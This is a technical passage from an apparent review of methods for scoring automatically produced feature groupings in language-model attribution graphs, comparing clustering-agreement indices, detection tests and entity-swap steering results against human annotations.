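A program can increase its coverage by using broader labels. For example, "Places in the United States" can include many features that "Texas" would exclude. Whether this lowers the feature detection score depends on which features the program leaves out.

The formula for the perfect judge also applies here, with $p$ as the share of ungrouped features that fit the label. Suppose an annotator groups a few features under "places" and 20% of the ungrouped features are also about places. A perfect judge would score only 45%. With the label "Texas", which fits perhaps 2% of the ungrouped features, it would score 91%. So when a grouping covers few features, its labels must be narrow for the judge to score well. But if a program groups every feature about a place, none remain among the wrong options, and the judge would score 100% with the label "places".

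A program could put all 207 relevant features into one group called "American places and their capitals" and leave out the grammar features. The judge would nearly always find the member, but the diagram would be useless. The test doesn't detect this problem because it never draws wrong options from other groups. For the same reason, mixing "say Austin" features with Texas features lowers a program's score only slightly, as long as the description covers both.

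Patel and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the program instruct GPT-5 mini to protect specific groups and not to merge "say color" into "say appearance". As a result, the program's labels are sometimes narrower than a person's. On the French prompt about the season after spring, its top-100 run had a "say summer" group, whereas the annotators had a more general group for seasons and times of year. On "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", it separated countries, nationality adjectives and names of languages, which the annotators had combined into broader groups. Broader labels therefore only partly explain why the program's groups are larger. It also finds many more features that fit each label.

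There may be no single correct number of groups. When Birardi and Paulo clustered about 8,000 features by their responses to probe prompts, three standard methods of choosing the number of clusters gave 8, 10 and 13, while Birardi and Paulo's own rules use four roles. These were clusters of feature types rather than supernodes on one graph, but the choice is similar. Checking whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step requires a Texas group, but a "places" group may be enough to check whether it used geography at all.

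Researchers can test for overly broad labels by drawing some of the wrong options from the grouping's other supernodes. For the "Texas" group, the judge would have to reject features from "Dallas" and "say Austin" as well as features about commas. A grouping with only one group would have no other supernodes to draw from, so researchers would have to set a minimum number of groups or report this case separately. The test would be harder for very fine groupings, because a group for Texas cities has close neighbours in groups for Texas law and Texas history. Researchers should therefore report this score beside the score obtained with wrong options from ungrouped features, and give the number of groups in each grouping.

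### Comparing groupings at equal coverage

A fair comparison of two groupings should use the same wrong options for both. The simplest common pool is the set of features that neither grouping includes. On the 15 graphs, the annotators and the full run together grouped at most 241 features, so if the graphs average 585 features, at least about 344 would remain. Both groupings would be tested against the same comma and preposition features, and neither would lose points for members that only the other included.

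A common pool has two drawbacks. First, the full run grouped far more features than the annotators did, so its choices would largely determine what was left in the pool. If it wrongly discarded a basketball feature that the annotators had also missed, the human basketball group could still lose a point because of that feature. Second, with a method like ADAG, the pool would be empty. Another solution, which takes more work, is to have an independent rater check each question and remove any wrong option that fits the group's description. The rater would need to see the example texts, since a feature's written description can be wrong.

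The second step is to plot the score against coverage. Researchers would run the program on the top 25, 50, 100 and 200 features and on the whole graph, score every run with the common pool, and draw a curve. A human grouping is a single point on the same plot. If it lies above the curve, the annotators did better than the program did with the same number of features.

The published scores don't use a common pool, so they allow only a rough version of this comparison. The annotators' 33.7 features fall between the program's top-50 run, with 26.9, and its top-100 run, with 48.5. Linear interpolation between these runs gives the program estimated scores of 81.5% on feature detection and 81.8% on text detection at 33.7 features. At equal coverage, the program therefore leads by about 15 points on feature detection and has no lead on text detection. With the full run, its leads would be 27 points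 and 1.4 points, respectively.

Each point on the curve also needs its own random groupings, with the same number and sizes of groups as the real grouping at that point. Small random groups should score higher on feature detection, since a short description can cover a larger share of their members. In the minimum-size check, the random scores do fall slightly as smaller groups are removed, from 22.1% to 21.4%.

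Matching the sizes could change the program's apparent lead. Against the single random score of 22.1%, the human groups cover 57% of the distance from random to perfect and the full run covers 92%. Suppose random groups of human size scored 35% and random groups of the full run's size scored 15%. The human figure would fall to 49% and the program's would stay at about 92%, widening its lead. Small groups are penalized for missed members but probably have an easier random baseline, and the published scores are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

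Even at equal coverage, the program and the annotators may have chosen different features. To separate this choice from the grouping, researchers could give the program the features that the annotators grouped, with the labels removed, and require it to place all of them in the same number of supernodes as the annotators used. Coverage and the set of possible wrong choices would then be identical, so any remaining difference would come from how the program and the annotators grouped the features.

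## Measuring agreement between two groupings

A detection test scores each grouping separately, so comparing scores doesn't show whether a person and a program put the same features together. They could get the same score with entirely different groups. To measure agreement, we have to compare the members of their groups directly.

### Counting pairs

The usual way to compare two groupings is to check, for each pair of features, whether each grouping puts them in the same group. This method ignores group names, which are a poor guide to membership because two groups called "Texas" can have different members, and the same set of features can have different names.

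In an invented graph with 12 features, the annotator puts features 1, 2 and 3 in a "Texas" group and features 4, 5 and 6 in a "say Austin" group, and leaves the other six ungrouped. The program puts 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 in one group and 4, 5, 9 and 10 in another, and leaves 6, 11 and 12 ungrouped. For now, we treat each ungrouped feature as a group of its own.

Twelve features form 66 pairs. The annotator puts 6 of these pairs together and the program 16. Four pairs are together in both groupings (1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 4–5), and 48 are apart in both. The Rand index, which William Rand introduced in 1971, is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree:

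$$\text{Rand index} = \frac{4 + 48}{66} = 0.79$$

This looks high, but a program that grouped nothing would score 0.91, because it would agree with the annotator on the 60 pairs that the annotator kept apart. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, note that pairs kept apart in both groupings come to dominate the index as the number of elements grows. On Birardi and Paulo's Dallas graph, which has 1,182 features, a program that grouped nothing would score above 0.999 against the human annotation of 21 features.

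The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. Hubert and Arabie's version from 1985 is the most common. Let $n_H$ be the number of pairs that the human puts together, $n_P$ the number that the program puts together, $n_{HP}$ the number together in both, and $n$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{n_{HP} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_H + n_P) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{n_H\, n_P}{n}$$

$E$ is the number of shared pairs we would expect if we shuffled the features at random among groups of the same sizes. Here it is 6 × 16 / 66, or about 1.45, so

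$$\text{ARI} = \frac{4 - 1.45}{11 - 1.45} = 0.27$$

The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones, as with the rescaled detection score. It is negative if two groupings agree less than we would expect by chance. The empty grouping now scores 0.

The two groupings have much in common but score only 0.27, partly because the program's groups are larger than the human groups. If the program had put feature 6 in its second group instead of feature 9, it would have kept both human groups intact, but the index would have risen only to 0.48.

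### Three ways to treat ungrouped features

The adjusted Rand index assumes that every feature belongs to exactly one group, so researchers have to decide what to do with ungrouped features. In the example, this choice can move the index from perfect agreement to almost none:

| Treatment of ungrouped features | Features compared | Pairs together (human / program / both) | Expected shared pairs | ARI |
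|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare only features that both grouped | 5 | 4 / 4 / 4 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Treat each ungrouped feature as its own group | 12 | 6 / 16 / 4 | 1.45 | 0.27 |
| Treat all ungrouped features as one group | 12 | 21 / 19 / 7 | 6.05 | 0.07 |

The five features that both the person and the program grouped are 1 to 5. Both put 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, so they agree completely and the score is (4 − 1.6) / (4 − 1.6) = 1. This version tests whether a person and a program sort the same features in the same way. It leaves out features that only one of them grouped, so a program could score 1 by grouping very little.

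Treating ungrouped features as groups of one is appropriate for checking whether a reader would see the same features together in both diagrams. The program loses points for adding features 7, 8, 9 and 10 and for leaving out feature 6.

The last version also measures whether the annotator and the program leave out the same features. The annotator's six ungrouped features add 15 pairs to the human total, and the program's three add 3 to its own. Shared pairs rise from 4 to 7, which gives (7 − 6.05) / (20 − 6.05) = 0.07. One of the new shared pairs is features 7 and 8, both of which the annotator left out and the program put in its "Texas" group. The pair counts as agreement because the two features are together in both groupings, even though the annotator and the program disagree about both.

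This version also depends heavily on how severely researchers prune the graph. Suppose a looser threshold adds 100 comma features, which both the annotator and the program leave ungrouped. The index rises from 0.07 to 0.62 if all ungrouped features form one group, but only from 0.27 to 0.36 if each is its own group. It stays at 1.00 on the five shared features. A high score with one large ungrouped group may therefore reflect little more than agreement about which features to leave ungrouped.

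Reporting the choice of features separately from the sorting is clearer. In the example, the annotator and the program grouped ten features between them, and both grouped five of these, so the overlap in their choices is 0.5. Their agreement on those five is 1.00. Researchers should also report the number of shared features, because perfect agreement on a few can be luck. Five features can be split into a group of three and a group of two in only ten ways, so a random split of those sizes would match one time in ten.

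#### The effect of a large difference in coverage

On the 15 demonstration graphs, the gap in coverage would make a single index almost meaningless. Suppose again that each graph has 585 features, that the annotators' groups have about 5.1 members each and that the groups from the program's full run have 25. Suppose also that every human group lies entirely inside one of the program's groups, with no two in the same one. The annotators then put about 69 pairs together and the program about 2,490. All 69 human pairs are shared, and we would expect about one by chance. With each ungrouped feature as its own group,

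$$\text{ARI} = \frac{69 - 1}{1{,}280 - 1} \approx 0.05$$

The program would have kept every human group together and still scored close to 0. An index of 0.05 could therefore mean that the program disagreed with the annotators about nearly everything or that it only added features. The ambiguity would disappear if the program sorted exactly the features that the annotators grouped.

### Counting features instead of pairs

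Pair counts give large groups a lot of weight. A group of 25 features has 300 pairs and a group of 5 has 10, so a group with five times as many features counts 30 times as much. If a program makes one huge group and several small ones, its adjusted Rand index mostly reflects the huge one.

Adjusted mutual information, which Vinh, Epps and Bailey set out in a 2010 paper, is less affected by this. Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's group in one grouping helps us predict its group in the other. If $a_i$ is the size of human group $i$, $b_j$ the size of program group $j$, $n_{ij}$ the number of features in both and $N$ the number of all features, then

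$$\text{MI} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N} \ln \frac{N\, n_{ij}}{a_i\, b_j} \qquad\qquad \text{AMI} = \frac{\text{MI} - E[\text{MI}]}{\text{MI}_{\max} - E[\text{MI}]}$$

If each ungrouped feature in the example counts as its own group, the mutual information is 1.19. Shuffled groupings average 0.96, because groups of one make it easy to identify a feature even at random. A common choice for the maximum is the average of the two groupings' scores when each is compared with itself, which is 1.64 here. The adjusted score is then (1.19 − 0.96) / (1.64 − 0.96), or 0.34. Gates and Ahn list several other choices for the maximum, and using the larger of the two self-comparison scores would lower the adjusted score to 0.24. A study that reports adjusted mutual information should therefore state which maximum it used.

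Both indices combine all disagreements into one number. B-cubed, a measure from computational linguistics, distinguishes features that the program added to a group from those it left out. For each feature, it computes precision, the share of the feature's program group that also belongs to its human group, and recall, the share of its human group that also belongs to its program group. Feature 1 is in a program group of five, three of which are in its human group, so its precision is 3/5. All three members of its human group are in the program group, so its recall is 1.

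We can average precision over the nine features that the program grouped and recall over the six that the annotator grouped:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{3 \times \tfrac{3}{5} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{5} + 2 \times \tfrac{2}{4} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{9} = 0.41 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3 \times 1 + 2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}}{6} = 0.78$$

So the program mostly kept the human groups together but added many features to them, which we could not have learned from the index of 0.27 alone. The standard version averages over all 12 features and gives 0.56 and 0.89. These scores are higher partly because features 11 and 12, which are ungrouped in both, count as perfect matches. As with the adjusted Rand index, adding comma features would raise them further.

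B-cubed has no built-in correction for chance. Recall is 1 when a single group contains every feature, and precision is 1 when each feature has its own group. Researchers therefore need to report both scores, along with the scores of random groupings that have the same group sizes.

B-cubed is probably the most useful measure for supernodes when the program groups many more features than the person does. The adjusted Rand index suits two groupings of the same features when the groups are similar in size, and adjusted mutual information is a better single score when some groups are much larger than others.

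### The choice of random model

Hubert and Arabie's correction assumes that a random grouping has the same number of groups as the real one and the same group sizes. Gates and Ahn call this the permutation model and argue that many clustering methods violate it. K-means, for example, fixes the number of groups but not their sizes. Gates and Ahn derive corrections for two other models, one that draws from all groupings with the same number of groups and one that draws from all possible groupings.

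They also recommend a one-sided comparison, in which only the program's grouping is random, when the other grouping is a fixed reference such as a human annotation. This makes no difference under the permutation model, but it does under the other two.

If a random grouping puts a given pair together with probability $r$ and the human grouping puts a share $g$ of all pairs together, the expected Rand index is $rg + (1 - r)(1 - g)$. In the example, $g$ is 6/66 and the actual Rand index is 0.788. The program has five groups, counting each ungrouped feature as its own group.

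| Random model | Chance that a pair is together | Expected Rand index | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group sizes | 0.242 | 0.711 | 0.27 |
| Five groups of any size | 0.179 | 0.763 | 0.11 |
| Any number of groups of any size | 0.161 | 0.777 | 0.05 |

Every row compares the same two groupings. The score falls under the last two models because the program puts more pairs together than a typical random grouping does under those models, while the annotator puts few together. Under the permutation model, the random groupings also have the program's large groups, so the program's group sizes don't lower the score in the same way.

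The choice of random model can also change which method looks better. Gates and Ahn found that it could drastically change the ranking of pairs of clusterings by similarity, and illustrated its effects with gene-expression data and images of handwritten digits. The model with a fixed number of groups is the closest match for ADAG, because Arora and colleagues set the number of clusters by hand and k-means determines their sizes. Patel and colleagues' program chooses both the number and the sizes.

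The permutation model is still a reasonable default for supernodes, because it separates which features belong together from how large the groups should be. But adjusted Rand indices from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same random model and treated ungrouped features the same way.

### What the published studies report

None of the three main papers on automatic grouping appears to report how much the membership of its groups overlaps with that of human groups. Patel and colleagues compare the two by their detection scores and show side-by-side diagrams for eight of the 15 prompts. The diagrams suggest broad agreement on the main steps. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, for example, both have a basketball group. The program also adds groups that the annotators don't have, including one for Spanish-language context on the Spanish version and a "say football"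 group on the French one. But groups with matching names may still have different members. The program and the annotators worked on the same graphs, and Patel and colleagues released their data, so it should be possible to calculate the agreement without new annotation.

Arora and colleagues had both supernodes selected by hand for the Dallas prompt and clusters that ADAG produced from the capitals prompts. They used the supernodes to compare descriptions, but didn't report how well the clusters matched them. Birardi and Paulo compared their Dallas groups with the human ones on completeness, replacement and steering, but not on which features the groups contained.

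The adjusted Rand index that Birardi and Paulo report compares two automatic groupings of the same features. The first uses their rules to assign features to roles such as Semantic-Concept and Say-X. The second applies standard clustering methods to six summary measurements of the features. On about 8,000 features pooled from four kinds of prompt, the index was 0.51 between the roles and four k-means clusters, and about 0.62 between the roles and roughly ten Gaussian mixture clusters.

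The higher score with ten clusters is a little surprising, since there are only four roles. One likely reason is that some roles contain distinct subtypes. Birardi and Paulo found that Semantic-Dictionary features fall into two separate regions, which ten clusters can keep apart without mixing either with other roles. The agreement also varied a lot between kinds of prompt:

| Prompts about | ARI between roles and four k-means clusters |
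|---|---|
| State capitals | 0.35 |
| Authors of books | 0.50 |
| Founders of companies | 0.60 |
| First names of painters | 0.24 |

These scores show that the rules partly match natural divisions in the measurements. They are weak evidence about supernodes, because a role is much broader than a supernode. For example, "say Austin" and "say Texas" features have the same role but belong in different supernodes. Some agreement is also expected because the clustering and the rules use closely related information.

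In a test in the same appendix, changing each of the rules' four main thresholds by 10% changed the roles of 0.05% to 1.5% of the features. The roles are therefore fairly stable, but the test didn't cover the names that determine which supernode a feature joins.

#### Agreement between graphs for different prompts

Birardi and Paulo also checked whether a feature that appears in the graphs for two related prompts goes into the same supernode in both. For state capitals, it did in 77% of cases. In another 16%, it went into a different supernode, usually one that fitted the new prompt, and in the remaining 7% the two supernodes were unrelated. For books, 40% of the assignments were unrelated, though Birardi and Paulo suspect that their keyword matching handled literary names badly.

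The Dallas and Oakland graphs shared 148 features, 29 of which changed supernode. Fifteen of these moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". A comparison by name would count this as a change, but a pair count would treat it as agreement because the 15 features are still together. Researchers who want to compare names across prompts should do so separately from membership.

### Why low agreement need not mean a bad grouping

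A program can disagree with a person because it uses finer groups. Suppose an annotator puts ten features in a "say a capital" group and the program splits them into two groups of five. Only 20 of the annotator's 45 pairs stay together, even though the program put no feature in the wrong kind of group. For these features, B-cubed precision would still be 1, but recall would be 0.5. ADAG's clusters for the capitals prompts include "capital city first token", "capital city initiation" and "state capitals broad", which a person might well have combined.

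The program may also add near-duplicates that the annotator never opened. This lowers precision but leaves recall high, as in the 12-feature example. Researchers have to examine the added features to find out whether they belong in the group.

Two sensible groupings can agree less than we would expect by chance. Suppose a model has eight features, of which two detect "Texas", two promote "Texas", two detect "capital" and two promote "capital". An annotator who sorts them by subject makes a Texas group and a capital group, each with four features. A program that sorts them by role makes a group that detects words and a group that promotes them. Only four pairs of features are together in both groupings, compared with the 5.1 expected by chance, so the adjusted Rand index is −0.17. Both groupings are still useful, since sorting by subject shows which concepts the model uses and sorting by role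 shows where it moves from reading the prompt to choosing an answer.

High agreement with an annotator doesn't prove that a program's grouping is good. The program could repeat the annotator's mistakes, or match the human groups closely just by grouping features that share a token. Researchers should therefore report how well the shared-token rule alone agrees with the annotator, alongside the program's result. It would also be useful to report how well a second annotator agrees with the first, because people may disagree about where a feature belongs.

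The list of disagreements may be the most informative result. An independent rater could look at each pair of features that the annotator put together and the program separated, or the reverse, and judge whether they belong together without knowing which choice the program made. If the rater agreed with the program about as often as with the annotator, a low agreement index would be poor evidence against the program.

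## Testing groups by changing the model's activity

A group can have a clear description and match a human annotator's group without having the effect its name suggests. Researchers can test the effect by steering. If the "Texas" features carry the model's intermediate step, replacing them with "California" features should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues tried this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found the California features by tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then suppressed the Texas group and activated the California features on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in a place that isn't a US state required a stronger intervention.

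### The entity swap

In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo turned this experiment into a standard test called the entity swap. In one swap, the source is Indiana and the target is Minnesota. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, the model first answers "Indianapolis". The swap multiplies the contributions of features in the Indiana groups by −2 and of features in the Minnesota groups by 20. The model then answers "St", the start of "St. Paul".

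The swaps covered four domains, all with two-step questions: the capital of the state containing a city (50 entities), the author of the book featuring a character (10), the founder of the company that makes a product (12), and the first name of the painter of a painting (10). Every entity serves as the source for every other one in its domain, which gives 2,450, 90, 132 and 90 pairs, respectively.

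A swap counts as a hit if the output contains the target answer or one of its longer words, or if the output's first token is a piece of the answer. The researchers chose this rule after reading outputs that a stricter rule had marked as misses. Most of those outputs did give the right answer, for example one token late. Loosening a rule after seeing the results can favour the method under test, but the researchers scored every control by the same rule, and the controls still rarely passed. The rule looks too loose in places, since an output that names only "Oklahoma" would seem to count as a hit for "Oklahoma City".

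A swap is a more demanding test than turning a group up or down, which is what Patel and colleagues did with their program's intermediate-step groups, because a swap has to produce one particular answer. It also works less well on groups that mix features with opposing effects, because those effects partly cancel when the group is amplified. Arora and colleagues kept such features apart for the same reason.

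A hit is good evidence that the groups have the effect their names suggest. A miss is weaker evidence against this, because the swap also depends on the dictionary, the attribution graph and the steering strength. For example, the graph holds attention fixed, but attention can change during the swap. Steering can also be too strong. At the standard multiplier of 20, the output for swaps towards Oklahoma often began with a fragment of computer code, and lowering the multiplier to 5 fixed 37 of 42 pairs.

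Some misses do suggest that a group is badly labelled. When the target was Kansas, one output was Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. The features in the "Kansas" group apparently represent Kansas cities in general, so changing the strength would not fix this miss.

### What each control keeps equal

Amplifying a hundred features twentyfold will change almost any answer, so the program's groups need to be compared with other sets of features. Birardi and Paulo used three controls.

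Each of their random sets has the same number of features in each layer as the program's set. They drew three sets per pair, using only features outside every concept group in the domain. This keeps stray Minnesota features out of the control, but it may also make the control easier to beat, because the features the program left out may have less effect on the output, and matching the sets by layer doesn't correct for that.

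The top-influence sets deal with this. If the program's set has a total influence of $B$, and $I_{(i)}$ is the influence of the $i$-th most influential feature in the graph, the control uses the top $K$ features, where

$$K = \min\left\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} I_{(i)} \geq B\right\}$$

The researchers calculated $K$ separately for the source and the target. For example, if the program's set has three features with influences of 20, 15 and 5, $B$ is 40. If the graph's most influential feature has an influence of 50, the control contains only that feature. Matching influence therefore tends to make the control smaller, and the program's sets did contain many more features than the top-influence sets. None of the controls matches both the number of features and their influence.

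For the Dallas graph, the researchers also shuffled the group labels on the human annotator's features. The swap uses these labels to decide which features to amplify, so a wrong label makes it amplify the wrong features. This control keeps the features the annotator chose and tests whether they are labeled correctly.

### Results in four domains

The table shows the share of pairs with a hit. For the program's groups and the random sets, a pair counts as a hit if any of several attempts succeeded.

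| Domain | Pairs | Program's groups | Random sets | Top-influence sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The program's groups score far higher in the first three domains. The result for painters is unclear. The top-influence run covered only 56 of the 90 pairs, and the program's groups scored 16.1% on those. They alone succeeded on eight pairs, and the control alone succeeded on three. If both methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 23% of the time.

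First names are also a hard target, because a name like "Claude" has many associations unrelated to painting. The transcoder's errors take up more of the graph in this domain than in the others, which leaves fewer features to steer.

The founders result for top-influence sets supposedly covers 132 pairs. The program's groups hit 44 pairs that the control missed, and the control hit none that the program's groups missed. On 132 pairs, that would give the program's groups a lead of 33 points, but Birardi and Paulo report a lead of 48.9 points, which is 44 out of 90. So the comparison seems to cover 90 pairs, on which the program's groups scored 50.0%.

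The random score for state capitals, 0.7% for the best of three sets, is also doubtful. Elsewhere the researchers report that single random sets succeed 4.6% of the time at the standard strength. The best of three sets can't succeed less often than a single set does on average, so the two figures can't both be right under one scoring rule. Even if 4.6% is correct, the three sets together could succeed on at most about 14% of pairs at that strength.

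The significance tests overstate the precision of the results. For state capitals, the reported $p$ is far below $10^{-30}$, but the test treats 2,450 pairs as independent when they come from only 50 groupings. A poor grouping for Kansas would affect all 98 pairs that include Kansas. Resampling states instead of pairs would give a more accurate margin of error, and the 68.6-point lead would almost certainly still exceed it.

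The total number of runs also differs between the abstract (45,596) and the appendix (44,596). This may be a typing error, and it does not affect the hit rates.

### The effect of choosing the best variant

The 72.8% for state capitals is the share of pairs for which at least one setting worked. Each question involves three concepts: the one in the prompt (the city), the intermediate one (the state) and the answer (the capital). A swap can use the groups for any one, any two or all three concepts, which makes seven variants. The researchers tried all seven and kept the best for each pair.

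When a swap missed, they also searched for a better strength by trying seven multipliers from 0.1 to 20, stopping at the first hit. If none worked, they made six more attempts in the range where the output was changing fastest. Most successful searches ended with a multiplier near 2.4 or 6.9. Multipliers of 50, 100 and 200 produced no hits on 80 pairs that had narrowly missed.

| Domain | All three concepts | Intermediate and answer only | Best of seven | Best of seven with strength search |
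|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.5% | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Authors of books | 5.6% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Founders of companies | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| First names of painters | 3.3% | 1.1% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

Leaving out the groups for the concept in the prompt helps in three domains, and on books the improvement is very large. The features in these groups encode what the model has read, such as a character's name, and amplifying them seems to interfere with the new answer. This finding is useful for steering, and anyone could apply it as a fixed rule.

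Much of the remaining gain on state capitals comes from having more attempts. The seven variants each succeed on between 8.3% and 43.6% of pairs. If their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on about 85% of pairs. The actual figure is 69.8%, so their successes overlap somewhat, but choosing the best variant for each pair afterwards still scores 26 percentage points higher than using the best single variant for every pair.

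The controls had fewer attempts than the program's groups. The random sets had three draws and the strength search, and the top-influence sets had one variant and the search. A stricter comparison would limit the program's groups to one variant, the intermediate and answer groups, at the standard strength. They would lead the top-influence sets by 43.6% to 4.2% on state capitals, 66.7% to 4.4% on books and 34.1% to 1.1% on founders. On painters they would trail by 1.1% to 7.1%, with the difference in pairs noted above. So the extra attempts inflate the program's scores but don't explain its lead in the first three domains.

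The larger number of features doesn't explain it either, since random sets of the same size rarely succeed. The number may still matter when the features are the right ones. On swaps towards Facebook, all 67 of the program's target features could produce "Mark Zuckerberg", but the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features never did, at any strength from 20 to 200.

### Measures that random sets also pass

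Judged by whether the original answer disappeared, random features would have looked at least as good as the program's groups in most domains. These are the shares of swaps that suppressed the source answer, with all three concepts and the standard strength:

| Domain | Program's groups | Random sets |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% |
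| First names of painters | 37.8% | 74.4% |

Birardi and Paulo explain that removing an answer only requires disrupting enough of the computation behind it, whereas producing a chosen answer requires features that carry that answer. The twentyfold amplification probably contributes too, since turning up a hundred unrelated features would likely drown out the original answer. If a study only suppresses a "Texas" group, the disappearance of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence about the group unless matched random sets disrupt the answer clearly less.

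A different measure clearly separated the program's groups from random sets on state capitals, but barely did when the researchers tried it on books. They took swaps in which both answers' scores fell at first but the target's fell less, and checked whether the target's score ever rose above its level without steering. On state capitals, it rose above that level in 92% of these swaps with the program's groups and 29% with random sets. On books, the rates were 92% and 89%.

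They suggest that books have few possible answers with very distinctive authors, so almost any large disturbance pushes the target's score up at some point. The original gap may have had another weakness, because each percentage covers only the swaps that ended in this way, and the program's groups and the random sets were therefore judged on different pairs.

Birardi and Paulo then gave more weight to the target's margin, which is its largest lead in raw score over the best competing answer in the first ten tokens. Unlike a hit rate, the margin distinguishes a narrow miss from a complete failure. The comparison favoured the random sets, which had three draws and the strength search, while the program's groups had one attempt. The program's groups still had the larger margin in every domain, by 6.5 on books, 4.1 on state capitals, 2.3 on founders and 0.2 on painters.

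### The human groups on the Dallas graph

The Dallas graph is the only one in these experiments with a published human annotation. Birardi and Paulo swapped each of the other 49 states for Texas and varied only which Dallas features the swap amplified. Each variant counts as one attempt, including any strength search.

| Features amplified | States with a hit (of 49) | Successful attempts | Features per attempt | Influence per attempt |
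|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's groups | 40 | 30.1% | 96.5 | 0.067 |
| Human groups | 38 | 26.2% | 4.0 | 0.014 |
| Top 100 by influence | 6 | 12.2% | 100 | 0.146 |
| Top 21 by influence | 3 | 6.1% | 21 | 0.073 |
| Top 10 by influence | 3 | 6.1% | 10 | 0.051 |
| Top 200 by influence | 1 | 2.0% | 200 | 0.197 |
| Human features, shuffled labels | 0 | 0.0% | 3.4 | 0.004 |

The program and the annotator did about equally well, but the program amplified 96 features per attempt, compared with the annotator's four. A person who wants to know which features matter for the answer would therefore learn more from the annotator's groups. The annotator's groups also typically worked at a lower strength, with a median multiplier of 2.0 compared with 4.1 for the program's.

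#### How precise the tie is

The program's score of 40 out of 49 has a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 90% by Wilson's method, which mostly overlaps with the interval of 64% to 87% for the annotator's 38 out of 49.

Both methods were tested on the same 49 states, so we can compare them state by state. Only the human groups worked for swaps from Missouri and North Dakota. The program succeeded on two more states overall, so it must have succeeded on at least four where the human groups failed. A four-to-two split is what we would expect from two equally good methods. That split gives the most precise estimate possible, but the 95% interval for the difference still runs from about 6 percentage points in the annotator's favour to 14 in the program's, so we can't rule out a moderate advantage for either.

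These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of source state. All 49 swaps amplify features from one annotated graph, so adding more source states wouldn't show how the program compares with annotators on other prompts.

#### Whether the comparison was fair

The program and the annotator each had seven variants and a strength search, so they had the same number of attempts. But every condition suppressed the program's groups on the source side. A good result for the human groups therefore shows that they work as targets when suppressing the program's groups has already removed the original answer. Nobody has tested human groups on both sides of a swap.

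The top-influence sets again had only one variant, which partly explains their poor results. The human groups succeeded in 26.2% of individual attempts and the top 100 in 12.2%, a much smaller gap than 38 states to 6. At a 12.2% success rate, seven independent attempts would produce at least one success for about 60% of states.

In an earlier run, the top-influence sets used the program's labels and all seven variants. The top 21 succeeded on 63% of states, the top 100 on 69%, and the top 200 on 82%, the same as the program. Birardi and Paulo replaced this run because the control was supposed to lack the program's labels. That was right for testing influence alone, but the change removed six of the seven variants along with the labels, so the drop of 57 to 80 points can't be attributed entirely to losing the labels. Dividing the top-influence features into random groups and trying all seven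 variants would separate the two effects.

Their account of individual states seems to mix results from the two runs. It lists 22 states on which every method except shuffled labels succeeded, but in the final run the top 200 succeeded on only one state.

The shuffled labels come closest to the missing control because they had all seven variants. They never produced a hit, which is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that extra attempts alone don't produce the human groups' score. The shuffled sets had less than a third of the influence of the real ones, probably because each swap uses only the groups named after its concepts. Each concept appears in four of the seven variants, so an average of 4.0 features per attempt implies that only about seven of the annotator's features were ever amplified. Shuffling changes which seven are used, and the ones in this shuffle were apparently weak.

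Birardi and Paulo report only one shuffled condition. Unless they repeated the shuffle, its 49 failures count as a single random draw. A permutation test would need at least 19 shuffles, each scored on all 49 states, to reach p = 0.05. They could also keep only shuffles whose selected features have about the same influence as the real ones.

#### A possible difference in dictionaries

The human and automatic groups may use different kinds of features. Neuronpedia lists the human Dallas graph under Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders, and the graph's prompt begins with "Fact:". Birardi and Paulo's program used an instruction-tuned version of the model with a cross-layer transcoder and a prompt without that word.

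Feature numbers are specific to each dictionary. The human groups worked on 38 states, so the researchers presumably steered the right features, but they don't explain how they handled the difference in numbering. If they steered each set through its own dictionary, some of the contrast between 4.0 and 96.5 features could come from the dictionaries. A cross-layer feature can also write to many layers at once, so equal multipliers may not have equally strong effects.

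The human set has 22 features in five supernodes in the swap experiment but 21 features in the completeness comparison. One feature is unlikely to change the result, though it could matter more when an attempt amplifies only four features.

A second annotated graph would help more than resolving these details. A person needs one to two hours to annotate a graph, so they could annotate ten more state-capital graphs in 10 to 20 hours, using the same dictionary and prompt as the program. That would give eleven targets instead of one, and swaps between them could use human groups on both sides.

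## High scores without an explanation

Detection tests require far fewer resources than steering, but Patel and colleagues found a case where relying on them alone to check a grouping would have been a mistake.

### Groups about digits, not addition

They ran their program on about 200 sums of two- and three-digit numbers. Addition is a good test because researchers already know something about how a language model does it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two parallel paths, one that works out the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the answer. A helpful set of groups would show something similar.

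On 20 of these arithmetic graphs, the program's groups scored 70% on text detection and 87% on feature detection, about 20 points higher than the human groups on the 15 demonstration graphs. But the groups had names like "plus sign", "digit tokens", "year digits" and "digits and currency". A language model sorted all 1,885 group names from the 200 or so graphs by what they refer to:

| What the name refers to | Groups | Share |
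|---|---|---|
| Surface tokens, such as a digit or a plus sign | 1,228 | 65.1% |
| Producing a number ("say" groups) | 542 | 28.8% |
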